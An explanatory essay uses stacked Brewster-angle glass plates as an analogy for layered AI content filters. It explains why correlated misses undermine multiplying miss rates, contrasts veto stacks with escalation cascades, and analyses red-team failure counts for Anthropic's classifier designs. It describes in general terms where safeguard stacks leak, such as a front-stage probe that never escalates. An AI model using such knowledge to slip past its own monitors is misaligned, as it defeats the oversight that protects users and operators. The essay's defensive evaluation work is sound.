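# Stacked Brewster-angle plates and layered content filters: when imperfect filters multiply, and what correlated errors take away

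## The two kinds of stack, and the question they share

Companies that offer AI chatbots often place several content filters around the model to keep it from helping with weapons, break-ins and other misuse. Every filter lets some harmful material through, and the usual remedy is to add another. The argument for doing so is that the miss rates multiply. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the first misses 500. If the second misses 5% of those 500, then 25 get past both, which is 0.25% of the total.

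The two filters' misses may be related. The second filter misses 5% of harmful requests on average, but the 500 that got past the first may well be harder than average. If the second filter misses 200 of them, the pair lets through 2% of all harmful requests, eight times the 0.25% expected if the misses were unrelated. If the two filters miss exactly the same requests, the second stops none of the 500.

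The same question arises for a pile of glass plates, where physics can answer it. When the plates are set at Brewster's angle to a beam of light, each one removes some of one polarization and none of the other, so a long pile lets very little of the first through. Applying the same arithmetic to content filters requires knowing why it works for glass.

### Light at a tilted plate

Light's electric field oscillates across its direction of travel, and the direction of that oscillation is the light's polarization. When a ray strikes glass at a slant, the incoming and reflected rays lie in one plane. Light is p-polarized if its electric field is parallel to this plane and s-polarized (from the German *senkrecht*, "perpendicular") if its field is perpendicular to it. Ordinary lamplight is unpolarized and behaves like an equal mixture of the two.

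A surface generally reflects part of both polarizations, in proportions that change with the angle of incidence (the angle between the ray and a line perpendicular to the surface). At one angle, called Brewster's angle after the physicist David Brewster, it reflects no p-polarized light. For light arriving from air, the tangent of this angle equals the refractive index n of the glass, which measures how strongly the glass slows and bends light. For glass with n = 1.5, Brewster's angle is 56.3°, as Paschotta calculates in *Brewster's Angle*. The ray inside the glass then runs at 33.7° to the same line, and the two angles add up to 90°, as they always do at Brewster's angle.

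Textbooks often explain the missing reflection in terms of charges in the glass, which oscillate in response to the light. An oscillating charge radiates nothing along its own line of motion, and for p-polarized light at Brewster's angle, that line is the direction the reflected ray would take. Paschotta accepts this only as an aid to intuition, because the reflected ray travels in the air while the charges oscillate in the glass.

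S-polarized light has no such angle. At 56.3°, a surface with n = 1.5 reflects about 15% of it and transmits the other 85%. A plate reflects s-polarized light at both its front and back surfaces, yet still transmits nearly three quarters of it. The reflected beam is therefore purely s-polarized, while the transmitted beam is a mixture with modestly more p-polarized than s-polarized light. In *Polarization by Glass Plates*, a University of Colorado lecture demonstration, students check this with a red laser, a stack of plates and a polaroid sheet, and find that the reflected beam is linearly polarized and the transmitted beam only partly so.

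A weak filter can still be useful if light passes through it enough times. Laser builders put a single plate inside the resonator, where light travels back and forth repeatedly, and the extra loss for s-polarized light can force the laser to emit p-polarized light, as Paschotta notes in *Brewster Plates*. In a pile, the light instead passes through many plates in a row, and the next section gives the formulas for how much is transmitted.

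### What a content filter is and where it sits

A content filter is a program that sorts text into harmful and acceptable and blocks the harmful text. Most filters around AI systems are classifiers, models that learn from examples of both kinds and give each new text a score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the filter blocks any text that scores above it.

The simplest place for a filter is on the request, before the language model answers. A filter can also check the answer before the user has all of it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a system with one classifier at each place in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). But an answer can look harmless when it is read without the question, so the company's researchers later tried an exchange classifier, which judges the request and answer together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements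 in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by having people try to break them. The testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate was less than half as high, but that estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two weaknesses.

A filter can also sit inside the protected model. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes anyway as it produces text, so the probe adds almost no computation. A guard model requires much more computation because it is a separate language model, trained to classify requests or answers as harmful or not.

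Stacks can mix all of these. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven layers around one model for their experiments: two statistical checks on the wording of the request, a guard model, two activation probes, a standing instruction that primes the model to refuse, and a procedure that runs the model on slightly altered copies of the request and takes a vote.

The protected model is itself a layer, because developers train it to refuse dangerous requests. How much this layer contributes depends on who is asking. When Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written attempts to get around the safeguards, the model alone refused 14% and answered 86%. With the two classifiers in place, 4.4% succeeded, so the classifiers missed about one in twenty of the attempts that the model would have answered. Anthropic tested the layers together, so this figure already includes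 any overlap between the model's misses and the classifiers', and does not depend on assuming independence.

### Two errors, and the terms for them

A filter's miss rate is the share of harmful requests or answers that it lets through, or one minus its catch rate. Its false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that it refuses. A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate but raises the false refusal rate. A miss rate therefore means little on its own, since a filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero.

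Careful evaluators hold one error rate fixed before they compare the other. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations before the testers started. Their final system, which combines a probe with a separate classifier, flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's live traffic, against 0.38% for the company's earlier system. Some of those exchanges were presumably flagged correctly, so the rate of false refusals should be somewhat lower.

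Small percentages can still fall heavily on particular professions. People who defend computer networks have to ask about attacks all day. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase for the burden restrictive models place on these defenders while they respond to an incident.

Throughput is the share of the wanted input, either p-polarized light or legitimate requests, that gets through the whole stack. If two filters each refuse 1% of legitimate requests and their refusals overlap only by chance, their joint throughput is about 98%.

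The misses of two filters are independent if the second filter's miss rate on the cases that the first one missed equals its miss rate on all harmful cases. In the opening example, the second filter would miss 5% of the 500 cases that the first one missed, just as it misses 5% of all 10,000. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if this condition holds.

Different makers and designs do not guarantee independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, describes an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 programming problems to twelve language models. Programs from different models failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five of them achieved less than half the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed.

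With these terms the comparison fits in a table.

| | Pile of plates | Stack of filters |
|---|---|---|
| What should go | s-polarized light | harmful content |
| What should stay | p-polarized light | legitimate content |
| How a layer removes it | reflection | blocking |
| A miss | s-polarized light that passes a plate | harmful content that passes a filter |
| Damage to what should stay | lost p-polarized light | false refusals |

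The analogy between plates and filters is imperfect in two ways. A clean plate at exactly Brewster's angle reflects no p-polarized light, which would correspond to a filter that never blocks a legitimate request, and no such filter exists. The second difference matters more for the arithmetic. S-polarized light is unchanged by passing through a plate, so the next plate reflects the same share of it, but a harmful request that has passed one filter is probably harder to detect than most. If the second filter misses it for the same reason, multiplying the miss rates underestimates how many harmful requests pass both filters.

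The opening calculation holds for a veto stack, in which either filter can block alone, but not for an escalation cascade, in which a first stage that uses little compute only passes suspicious cases to a second stage, which uses more compute and decides whether to block them.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

People who recommend layers of filters usually argue from defence in depth rather than from the multiplication. Defence in depth is the principle that several successive protections should stand between a hazard and the harm it could do, so that one failure is survivable. Nuclear engineering has the most developed version. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, lays out five levels, each of which comes into play when the one before it fails. The first prevents abnormal operation, the second detects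 and controls it, the third brings in dedicated safety systems, the fourth limits the progress of a severe accident, and the fifth is the emergency response outside the plant.

The advisory group calls independence "a key element", but it spends more effort on the exceptions than on the rule. A fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident and also disable the equipment for coping with it, so designers keep redundant safety lines physically apart. Independent levels may not be feasible against a sudden failure of the reactor's pressure vessel, so the group asks for other precautions there, including the choice of materials, periodic inspection and wider safety margins. Nuclear engineers thus treat independence as something they have to build and check against each hazard. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) extends the principle to small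 modular reactors.

Intruders, unlike earthquakes, look for weak points. In *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, Gregoire finds no comparable guidance on independent levels for protecting nuclear sites against people. He observes that the physical barriers are not independent in any case, because detecting and delaying an intruder only helps if a response follows. Content filters are closer to nuclear security than to reactor safety, since some of the people who send harmful requests are trying to get past them.

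The other common justification for layering is an analogy by the psychologist James Reason, who compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. As Reason (2000) explains in *Human error*, the holes in the slices keep opening, shutting and moving, and an accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, takes the model to mean that holes open and close at random, which emphasises chance over deliberate action. On that reading, the model already assumes that the layers fail independently.

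Reason himself writes that mishaps are "far from being random" and that some holes come from "latent conditions", decisions by designers and managers that can leave weaknesses in place for years. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives an example. Hospitals use three checks against operating on the wrong side of a patient: the labels on the X-ray, a mark that the surgeon makes when first meeting the patient, and a second look at the mark and the record in the operating room. An emergency can open a hole in all three slices, because the technologist hurries and mislabels the film, the patient is unconscious, and the surgeon arrives with no time to spare. According to AHRQ, holes in health care line up distressingly often, and more often than they would if they were independent.

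Safety professionals disagree about whether the Swiss cheese model implies adding more slices. Perneger asked 85 people who knew the model well how it would make health care safer, allowing several answers. Seventy-six chose plugging a hole, and 27 chose adding a slice.

In AI safety, the Swiss cheese diagram is mostly used to argue for adding layers. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) includes a version with four layers (training, filters, monitoring after release and the resilience of society) and explains that if one safeguard fails, the others may still succeed. The passage does not discuss how often the others succeed in the cases where the first has failed.

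The answer can greatly change how often the whole stack fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) note that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both appeal to defence in depth, and imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together one time in ten, which is ten times as often as a single technique with a failure probability of 0.01.

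*CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defence for government chatbots, multiplies its layers' estimated bypass rates, then warns that the layers that rely on the meaning of the text are likely to fail together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains more broadly that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Alotaibi and Ahmed surveyed the research on language models in August 2026 and found that nobody had checked, for any pair of safeguards, whether the two fail on different inputs.

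The first measurements count against simply multiplying the layers' miss rates. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) summarises one measurement, on a stack with the same seven kinds of layer that Alotaibi and Ahmed used. In all fifteen pairs that could be measured, the two layers missed the same cases more often than the product of their separate miss rates would predict.

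## How a pile of plates removes polarized light, and when the removal multiplies

A glass plate at Brewster's angle transmits about 74% of the s-polarized light that reaches it. Ten such plates in a row transmit 5% if the reflected light leaves the beam for good, because the shares then multiply, as in the opening calculation for filters. If the reflected light stays between the plates, it gets further chances to pass, and the ten plates transmit 22%, about as much as five would if the shares multiplied.

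### One surface and one plate

The share of light that a surface reflects follows from formulas named after the French physicist Augustin-Jean Fresnel. Let θ be the angle of incidence and θ′ the corresponding angle inside the glass. Lintz, Guéna and colleagues, in *Demonstration of an optical polarization magnifier with low birefringence*, give the reflectances as

s-polarized: R = [sin(θ − θ′) / sin(θ + θ′)]²

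p-polarized: R = [tan(θ − θ′) / tan(θ + θ′)]²

At Brewster's angle, θ and θ′ add up to 90°. The tangent grows without limit as its angle approaches 90°, so the p reflectance falls to zero. The sine of 90° is 1, which leaves sin²(θ − θ′) for the s reflectance. Since θ′ = 90° − θ, this equals cos²(2θ), and since tan θ = n, the cosine of 2θ is (1 − n²)/(1 + n²). The reflectance of one surface for s-polarized light is therefore

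R = ((n² − 1)/(n² + 1))².

For n = 1.5 that is (1.25/3.25)², or 14.8%, and the other 85.2% enters the glass.

A single surface polarizes the transmitted beam only slightly. The usual measure is the degree of polarization, which is the difference between the p and s intensities divided by their sum. It is 0% for ordinary lamplight and 100% for a beam with only p or only s light. *Polarization and Polarimetry* (2014) gives a value of about 8% for unpolarized light that has crossed one glass surface at Brewster's angle.

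At the back surface the two angles trade places. That changes neither formula, so the back surface also reflects 14.8% of the s-polarized light and none of the p-polarized light. If the light reflected there simply vanished, the plate would transmit 0.852², or 72.6%. In fact it travels back to the front surface, which reflects 14.8% of it towards the back again, and so on. Adding up everything that eventually leaves through the back gives

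T = (1 − R)² × (1 + R² + R⁴ + …) = (1 − R)/(1 + R) = 2n²/(n⁴ + 1).

For n = 1.5 the result is 74.2%, so the bounces inside the plate add only 1.6 percentage points. The degree of polarization after one plate is exactly R, or 14.8%.

Plates with a higher refractive index remove more of the s-polarized light. Selenium, which is transparent in the infrared, has an index of about 2.46, and a selenium plate transmits only 32% of the s-polarized light. A germanium plate, with an index of about 4, transmits 12%. If the transmitted shares multiply, bringing the s-polarized light below 1% takes sixteen plates of ordinary glass, five of selenium or three of germanium. Physicists have built polarizers with about that many plates. *Polarizers*, Bennett's chapter in an optics handbook, lists several with five or six selenium films and others with one to three germanium plates.

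### Two laws for a pile

Suppose first that any light reflected from one plate towards another leaves the beam and never returns. Each plate then transmits the same share of whatever the previous one let through, and m plates transmit

[2n²/(n⁴ + 1)]^m.

Now suppose that all the reflected light stays in play. With two plates, some light passes the first, bounces off the second, bounces off the first and tries the second again. Each plate transmits a share T and reflects 1 − T, so the pair transmits

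T² × (1 + (1 − T)² + (1 − T)⁴ + …) = T/(2 − T).

For glass this is 59.0%, against 55.1% if the shares multiply.

The pattern for longer piles is easiest to see in the ratio of reflected to transmitted light. One glass plate reflects 0.347 times as much s-polarized light as it transmits. For two plates the ratio is exactly twice that, and every further plate adds another 0.347. A pile of m plates therefore transmits 1/(1 + 0.347m) of the s-polarized light. Written in terms of R, the law is

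(1 − R)/(1 + (2m − 1)R).

*Average transmission probability of a random stack* (Lu, Miniatura and Englert, 2009) gives an equivalent formula in terms of the transmission of a single plate.

The table compares the two laws for glass with n = 1.5, assuming that the plates lose no light to absorption or scattering.

| Plates | s-polarized light transmitted if reflected light leaves | Degree of polarization | s-polarized light transmitted if reflected light stays | Degree of polarization |
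|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.2% | 15% | 74.2% | 15% |
| 5 | 22.5% | 63% | 36.5% | 46% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 90% | 22.4% | 63% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 99.5% | 12.6% | 78% |

When light reflected between the plates stays in the stack, ten plates remove about as much s-polarized light as five would if the reflected light escaped, and twenty remove about as much as seven. Getting the s-polarized light below 1% takes 16 plates if the reflected light escapes and 286 if it stays.

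Under the second law, transmission falls so slowly because light that cannot escape sideways reflects back and forth among the plates until it leaves through one end of the pile. In a long pile, the chance that it leaves through the far end is roughly inversely proportional to the number of plates. Doubling the number of plates therefore roughly halves the transmitted light, whereas under the first law it squares the fraction transmitted.

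The plates' misses are independent under both laws. A stack with independent layers can therefore still let through more than the product of its miss rates if what a layer rejects can return, as refused users do when they try again. Correlated misses are a separate problem, and a stack of filters can have both.

### Which law a real pile follows

Physicists took more than a century to work this out. According to Lu and colleagues, Fresnel made an attempt in 1821 and George Gabriel Stokes improved on it in 1862. Stokes posed the problem in *On the Intensity of the Light* because experimenters often used piles of plates and wanted to know how the polarization depended on the number of plates. He assumed parallel plates of one material, thick enough to show none of the "colours of thin plates", so he could add intensities and ignore interference. He also allowed for glass that absorbs some light.

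Another formula, by Provostaye and Desains, also accounts for the light reflected between the plates. Textbooks kept printing wrong formulas for the pile, and Tuckerman published a review of them in 1947.

Bennett reports that Conn and Eaton tested the formulas by measuring the degree of polarization produced by a series of lacquer films with an index of 1.54 and a series of eight selenium films. Formulas that include the reflections inside each film but not those between films (the first law) gave the correct values. The formula of Provostaye and Desains (the second law) gave values that were much too low. For eight selenium films at Brewster's angle, the first law predicts a degree of polarization of 99.98% and the second only 89%, so even a rough measurement can distinguish them.

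This does not make the second law wrong. Conn and Eaton also pointed out that the amount of stray light that gets through depends on the spacing of the plates and on the diaphragm, the opening that limits the beam. If two parallel plates are 5 mm apart at Brewster's angle, a ray that reflects off the second plate and then off the first ends up parallel to the main beam but 8.3 mm to one side. If the beam and the opening behind the pile are both 3 mm wide, the stray ray misses the opening. If the plates are close together in a wide beam, the stray rays overlap the main beam and travel with it. Most real piles fall somewhere between the two laws, depending on the spacing, beam width and opening the builder chooses.

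Bird and Shurcliff suggested getting rid of the stray light altogether by fanning the plates, so that each one is tilted slightly differently from its neighbours. A ray that bounces between two plates then leaves at an angle to the main beam equal to twice the difference in tilt, so it eventually separates from the beam. Making each plate slightly wedge-shaped does the same for reflections inside the plate.

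In *Polarization of infra-red radiation*, Elliott and Ambrose describe a polarizer made of only three selenium films, which were not quite flat. This accidental unevenness helped by eliminating the loss of polarization from multiple reflections, and it didn't distort the transmitted beam because the films were only a few micrometres thick.

Lintz and colleagues built a pile with both wedges and a fan. They wanted to measure a rotation of about a millionth of a radian in the polarization of a laser beam that had crossed caesium vapour. A pile of plates can magnify such a rotation, because weakening one component of the electric field rotates the field. The magnification is the square root of the ratio between the p and s transmissions, so it also measures how well the pile removes s-polarized light.

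They used six small silica plates, each with a wedge of 12 arc minutes, and stacked them so that no two surfaces were parallel. The stray beams came out about 15 milliradians from the main beam, which spread by only about 1 milliradian. A lens focused the stray beams 1.5 mm from the main spot, and a diaphragm 0.4 mm wide blocked them.

Multiplication works very well for this pile, though it took considerable effort to achieve. With the plates at about 60°, the measured magnification was 2.85 in red light (2.834 calculated) and 2.79 in the infrared (2.745 calculated). If all the reflected light had stayed in the beam, six plates would have given only about 1.8.

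More recently, Li, Perrie and colleagues (2022), in *Near infrared performance of a pile-of-plates polariser*, used zinc selenide plates with an index of about 2.5. With six plates, the s transmission was 1/600 of the p transmission. The first law predicts about 1/1,000 for such a pile and the second about 1/14, so nearly all the reflected light must have left the beam. The measured ratio was still well above the first law's prediction, but a leak of less than one part in a thousand is enough to produce that gap. The same leak would be too small to notice in a pile of one or two plates, which is a reason to distrust a very small product even when each of its factors is accurate.

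### Interference and films that share a blind spot

Both laws are based on adding intensities, as Stokes did. But in a film only a few micrometres thick, the waves reflected from the front and back surfaces can reinforce or cancel each other, depending on the wavelength. So the s transmission of a single film varies between 100% and [2n²/(n⁴ + 1)]², the square of the value found by adding intensities. The lower limit is 55% for n = 1.5.

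At the favourable wavelengths, each film polarizes light as well as two films would without interference, so half as many are needed. Bennett calls this result "rather surprising". It explains why Hertz reached a degree of polarization of 99.5% with three selenium films, each 0.95 micrometres thick, over wavelengths from 6 to 17 micrometres. Without interference, three films at Brewster's angle would give about 94%.

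At the unfavourable wavelengths the film removes nothing. Bennett's example is a selenium film 2.016 micrometres thick, which transmits all the s-polarized light at wavelengths of 3.0, 4.6 and 9.2 micrometres. Adding more films of the same thickness does not help, because they all transmit the same wavelengths. Among glass plates and films, this is the nearest counterpart to a stack of content filters that all miss the same requests. Four of these films together still remove nothing at 4.6 micrometres, even though each looks like a decent polarizer when averaged over the spectrum, and multiplying the averages would predict a very good one.

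The remedy is to vary the thickness. Bennett calculates the transmission of four selenium films of 1.08, 1.44, 1.80 and 2.02 micrometres, assuming no reflections between them. The films fail at different wavelengths, so at least one works wherever another fails. The set's s transmission stays below 2% of its p transmission from 2.5 to 30 micrometres, and below 0.1% between 11 and 27 micrometres. In that second range, the four films do better than six would without interference. The drawback is greater sensitivity to angle, so the rays in the beam have to be very nearly parallel.

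Differences between the films help here because the designer knows exactly which wavelengths each thickness lets through and can choose the other thicknesses accordingly. Slight differences in thickness among the four films would not be enough. Bennett notes that small differences in thickness, or somewhat rough surfaces, can leave the interference in place, and that several experimenters found their polarizers had this problem.

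Waves can also interfere between plates, which complicates the second law. Lu and colleagues consider a row of identical plates with random gaps, from which no light escapes sideways. They call Stokes's formula incorrect for this case because it leaves out interference. They credit the correct treatment to Berry and Klein, who found in *Transparent mirrors* (1997) that the average *logarithm* of the transmission is the logarithm for one plate times the number of plates. In this sense the typical pile obeys the multiplication law, even though the light reflected between its plates is not removed.

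The average transmission itself is higher than the product of the plates' transmissions, because a few arrangements of the gaps let through far more light than the typical one. For three glass plates at Brewster's angle, multiplication gives 40.9% for the s-polarized light, the formula that Lu and colleagues derive for the average gives 48.0%, and Stokes's law gives 49.0%. They also computed the average numerically for piles of up to 200 plates and checked it against 400,000 simulated piles. The average falls exponentially as plates are added, unlike the transmission in Stokes's law, but more slowly than the product. They also prove that the product is a lower limit on the average for any number of plates, so multiplying never overestimates the average transmission and usually underestimates it.

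### What happens to the p-polarized light

An ideal plate at exactly Brewster's angle transmits all p-polarized light, so adding more plates doesn't dim it. A long pile looks dim in ordinary light because it removes the s-polarized half. *Transverse Anderson localization of light* (2015) gives an extreme case, in which p-polarized light at 56.3° passes without loss through 10,000 layers of glass and air of random thickness. Interference doesn't affect p-polarized light at this angle because none of it is reflected.

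Bennett mentions that Weiser chose piles of low-absorption glass plates to get more power out of pulsed ruby lasers, because a common type of crystal prism absorbed more of the light.

Real plates lose some p-polarized light, partly because of the angle. If the pile is slightly misaligned, or the beam converges or spreads, some light misses Brewster's angle and each surface reflects a little of it. The loss grows roughly with the square of the angular error. For ten glass plates, Fresnel's formulas give a loss of about 1% at 2° above Brewster's angle and about 7% at 5° above.

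Fanned plates cannot avoid this loss entirely, because plates at different tilts cannot all be at Brewster's angle. Lintz and colleagues calculated that the loss stayed under 3% over a range of several degrees for six silica plates. They also deliberately tilted the pile past Brewster's angle, from 55.4° to about 60°, which reduced the calculated s transmission from about 20% to 12.5% but lost 3% of the p-polarized light. This trade was worthwhile for their measurement, and it is similar to setting a stricter threshold on a content filter, which blocks more harmful content but also more harmless content.

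The other losses come from absorption in the plate and from scratches, dirt and flaws that scatter light out of the beam. These losses can be much larger than expected from the material's data sheet. Li and colleagues expected their four zinc selenide plates to transmit more than 96% of the p-polarized light but measured 83% to 84%. Six plates transmitted about 72%. They attribute this loss, 4% to 5% per plate, mainly to scattering from thin layers of crystal that polishing had damaged.

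Absorbed light cannot return to the beam, so absorption losses multiply whether or not the removal of s-polarized light does. If each glass plate absorbs 1% of both polarizations, the p throughput is 95.1% after five plates, 90.4% after ten and 81.8% after twenty. If the reflected light leaves the beam, ten plates are a reasonable choice, since they reduce the s-polarized light to about 5% while losing about a tenth of the p-polarized light. If the reflected light stays in the beam, ten plates leave about 19% of the s-polarized light. Using twenty plates removes a further 8.6 percentage points of p-polarized light and still leaves about 7% of the s-polarized light, even though the stray light loses a little more to absorption each time it crosses a plate.

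Even under the more favourable law, adding another plate eventually stops being worthwhile. The first plate removes 26.5% of the original s-polarized light and 1% of the original p-polarized light. By the twelfth plate, so little s-polarized light is left that the plate removes about 0.9% of each. Every plate after that removes more p-polarized light, which the stack is meant to keep, than s-polarized light.

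## First step: find out which layers block and which only escalate

Two filters that catch 99% and 95% of harmful requests can together miss 0.05% of them if either filter can block a request, or 5.95% if the first only escalates requests to the second. The word "cascade" is used for both arrangements. Electronics engineers use it for filters in series, each of which removes part of the signal, as each glass plate removes part of the s-polarized light. Anthropic uses it for a system in which the first classifier blocks nothing and only decides which exchanges a second classifier examines.

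You can tell a veto stack from an escalation cascade by tracing a request that a layer does not flag. The veto stack passes the request to the next layer, which may still block it, while the cascade lets it through without any later stage examining it.

### One pair of filters, wired both ways

Suppose 10,000 harmful requests reach the pair, and the two filters' misses are independent. In a veto stack, the 99% filter lets 100 requests through and the 95% filter stops 95 of those. Five requests, or 0.05%, get past both.

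In an escalation cascade, the 100 requests that the 99% filter misses get through without a second check. The filter sends the other 9,900 to the 95% filter, which blocks 9,405 and releases 495. In total, 595 requests (5.95%) get through, 119 times as many as in the veto stack.

If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, the joint miss rates are

veto stack: m₁ × m₂

escalation cascade: 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

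The filters' miss rates multiply in a veto stack, while their catch rates multiply in an escalation cascade. A third filter that also catches 95% would cut the veto stack's joint miss rate to 0.0025% but raise the cascade's to 10.65%. If the thresholds stay fixed, an extra cascade stage can only release requests that earlier stages flagged. Overlap between the filters' misses raises a veto stack's miss rate and slightly lowers a cascade's, but never below the miss rate of the cascade's weakest stage, here 5%.

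The optical equivalent of an escalation cascade would send the light reflected by the first plate, rather than the light it transmits, to a second plate, and count only what the second plate reflects as removed. A glass plate at Brewster's angle reflects 25.8% of the s-polarized light, so two plates at that angle would remove only 6.7% this way. The second plate would have no benefit, because the first reflects no p-polarized light and so never removes light that should pass. Content filters do sometimes flag content that should pass, and a second filter can correct some of those errors.

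### Why anyone would build an escalation cascade

The arithmetic is reversed for legitimate requests. Suppose one filter wrongly flags 5% of them and the other 1%, again independently. A veto stack refuses any request that either filter flags, so it refuses 5.95% of legitimate requests. An escalation cascade refuses only those that both flag, or 0.05%.

A cascade also saves compute. If a large classifier needs 100 units of compute to run on all traffic, a small one needs 1 unit, and the small one escalates 5% of the traffic, the cascade needs about 6 units. A veto stack can't save compute this way, because the large classifier must still check every request that the small one passes.

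Because a cascade reduces false refusals, an operator can also make its classifier stricter. If the operator accepts 0.1% false refusals, a classifier working alone can flag at most 0.1% of legitimate traffic. Behind a first stage that escalates 5% of legitimate traffic, it can flag 2% of the legitimate requests it receives, since 2% of 5% is 0.1%. The gain is smaller than these figures suggest, because escalated requests look more suspicious than average and the classifier would flag more of them at any given threshold. Still, a cascade with retuned thresholds can catch more than its second stage would alone at the same false refusal rate. In a veto stack, two layers have to split the 0.1% between them, roughly 0.05% each, so each has to be more lenient than it would be alone.

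Real stacks usually mix the two designs. Suppose the protected model refuses 60% of harmful requests, and the escalation cascade from the example checks the rest. The model and the cascade form a veto stack, although the cascade's own stages do not. If the misses are independent, the joint miss rate is 40% of 5.95%, or about 2.4%.

### Four designs at Anthropic

Anthropic's classifiers have gone through four designs in about a year, and the rule for combining the layers changed each time.

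The 2025 system was a veto stack, since either the request classifier or the answer classifier could block an exchange by itself. The model's own refusals added another layer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system required 23.7% more compute. More layers of the same kind would not have helped with exchanges that were harmful only when the request and answer were read together.

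The exchange classifier then replaced the two earlier classifiers, so the model's own refusals were the only other layer whose miss rate could multiply with its own. It needed 50% more computing than the two combined.

To reduce computing, Anthropic built an escalation cascade in which a lightweight exchange classifier sends the exchanges it flags to a larger, more accurate one. Many false flags are acceptable at the first stage because each one uses some extra computing but does not by itself cause a refusal. The classifiers' computing use fell to 28% of the 2025 level.

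The production system that the company described in January 2026 uses an activation probe as its first stage. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how little computation a probe needs with Google's open Gemma models. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). Running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

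The researchers ran the new system for a month as a shadow deployment on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, so it scored exchanges without controlling what users received. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal, or about one in every 110 that the probe escalated.

The final score combines the probe's estimate of the chance of harm with the Haiku classifier's. It is a weighted average of their log-odds, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance of harm, and higher values mean a greater chance. If the probe's estimate is 90% and the classifier's is 20%, their log-odds are 2.20 and −1.39. The weighted average is 0.58, which corresponds to a 64% chance of harm.

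Suppose every threshold is 50%. A veto stack would block this exchange because the probe flags it, and a pure escalation cascade would release it because the classifier does not. The blended system blocks it. If the classifier instead put the chance at 5%, the blend would drop to 47% and the exchange would go through, because a confident score from either part can outweigh a mild one from the other.

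Neither multiplication rule gives the miss rate of a blend. An evaluator needs both scores for every test case to find it. As in an escalation cascade, though, the system cannot block an exchange that the probe never escalates. The probe's miss rate at the escalation threshold is therefore a lower limit on the miss rate of the whole classifier system, and an outside evaluator should ask for it.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the blend on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing, again holding every system to a 0.1% refusal rate. The probe and the small classifier together stopped more attempts than either alone, partly because their errors differed. A version that ran the classifier only when the probe flagged an exchange still beat the classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computation. The researchers chose the weights on the same exchanges they used for scoring, which inflates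 the result, though equal weights did nearly as well.

Any classifier that checks an answer while the model is still writing it also acts as a veto stack, because one flag at any point stops the rest of the answer. A long answer therefore gives the classifier many chances to catch harm and as many to raise a false alarm. Anthropic's researchers reduced the false alarms by averaging the probe's score over neighbouring tokens. Averaging over about 16 tokens worked best in their tests, and much shorter or longer windows did worse.

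How the layers are connected also determines what happens when one fails. The researchers found that faults in the surrounding software could let content bypass the classifiers. If one layer of a veto stack stops working, the others still block what they blocked before, but if the probe at the front of an escalation cascade stops escalating, the classifier behind it receives nothing.

### What the red-team counts can support

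Anthropic paid outsiders to attack, or "red-team", each design. It counted a serious failure when a single attack method got answers to at least six of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table gives the results with exact 95% Poisson intervals, the ranges of underlying failure rates that fit the counts if failures occur independently and at a constant rate.

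| Design | How the classifiers combine | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per million attempts (95% interval) | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | veto | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | one classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | escalation | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
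| Production system | escalation, then a blended score | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

All four intervals overlap. The production system has the lowest estimate, but its true rate could be higher than the 2025 design's estimate of 18.7. If those two designs were equally easy to break, the production system would have at most one of their fourteen combined failures about 15% of the time. In the same comparison for the exchange classifier, the chance of it having at most two of the fifteen combined failures is about 25%.

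Pooling the results of the three newer designs, which all judge the exchange as a whole, gives moderate evidence that this approach helps. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts. If they were no better than the 2025 design, the 2025 design would have 13 or more of the 21 failures by chance about 4.5% of the time, or about 7% counting differences in either direction.

The counts provide almost no evidence for ranking the three newer designs. If the production system failed at the same rate as the two-stage cascade, it would do at least this well about half the time. With one failure, the company would have needed about 560,000 attempts, nearly three times as many as it collected, to bring the upper limit on the production system's failure rate below the 2025 design's lower limit of 10 per million.

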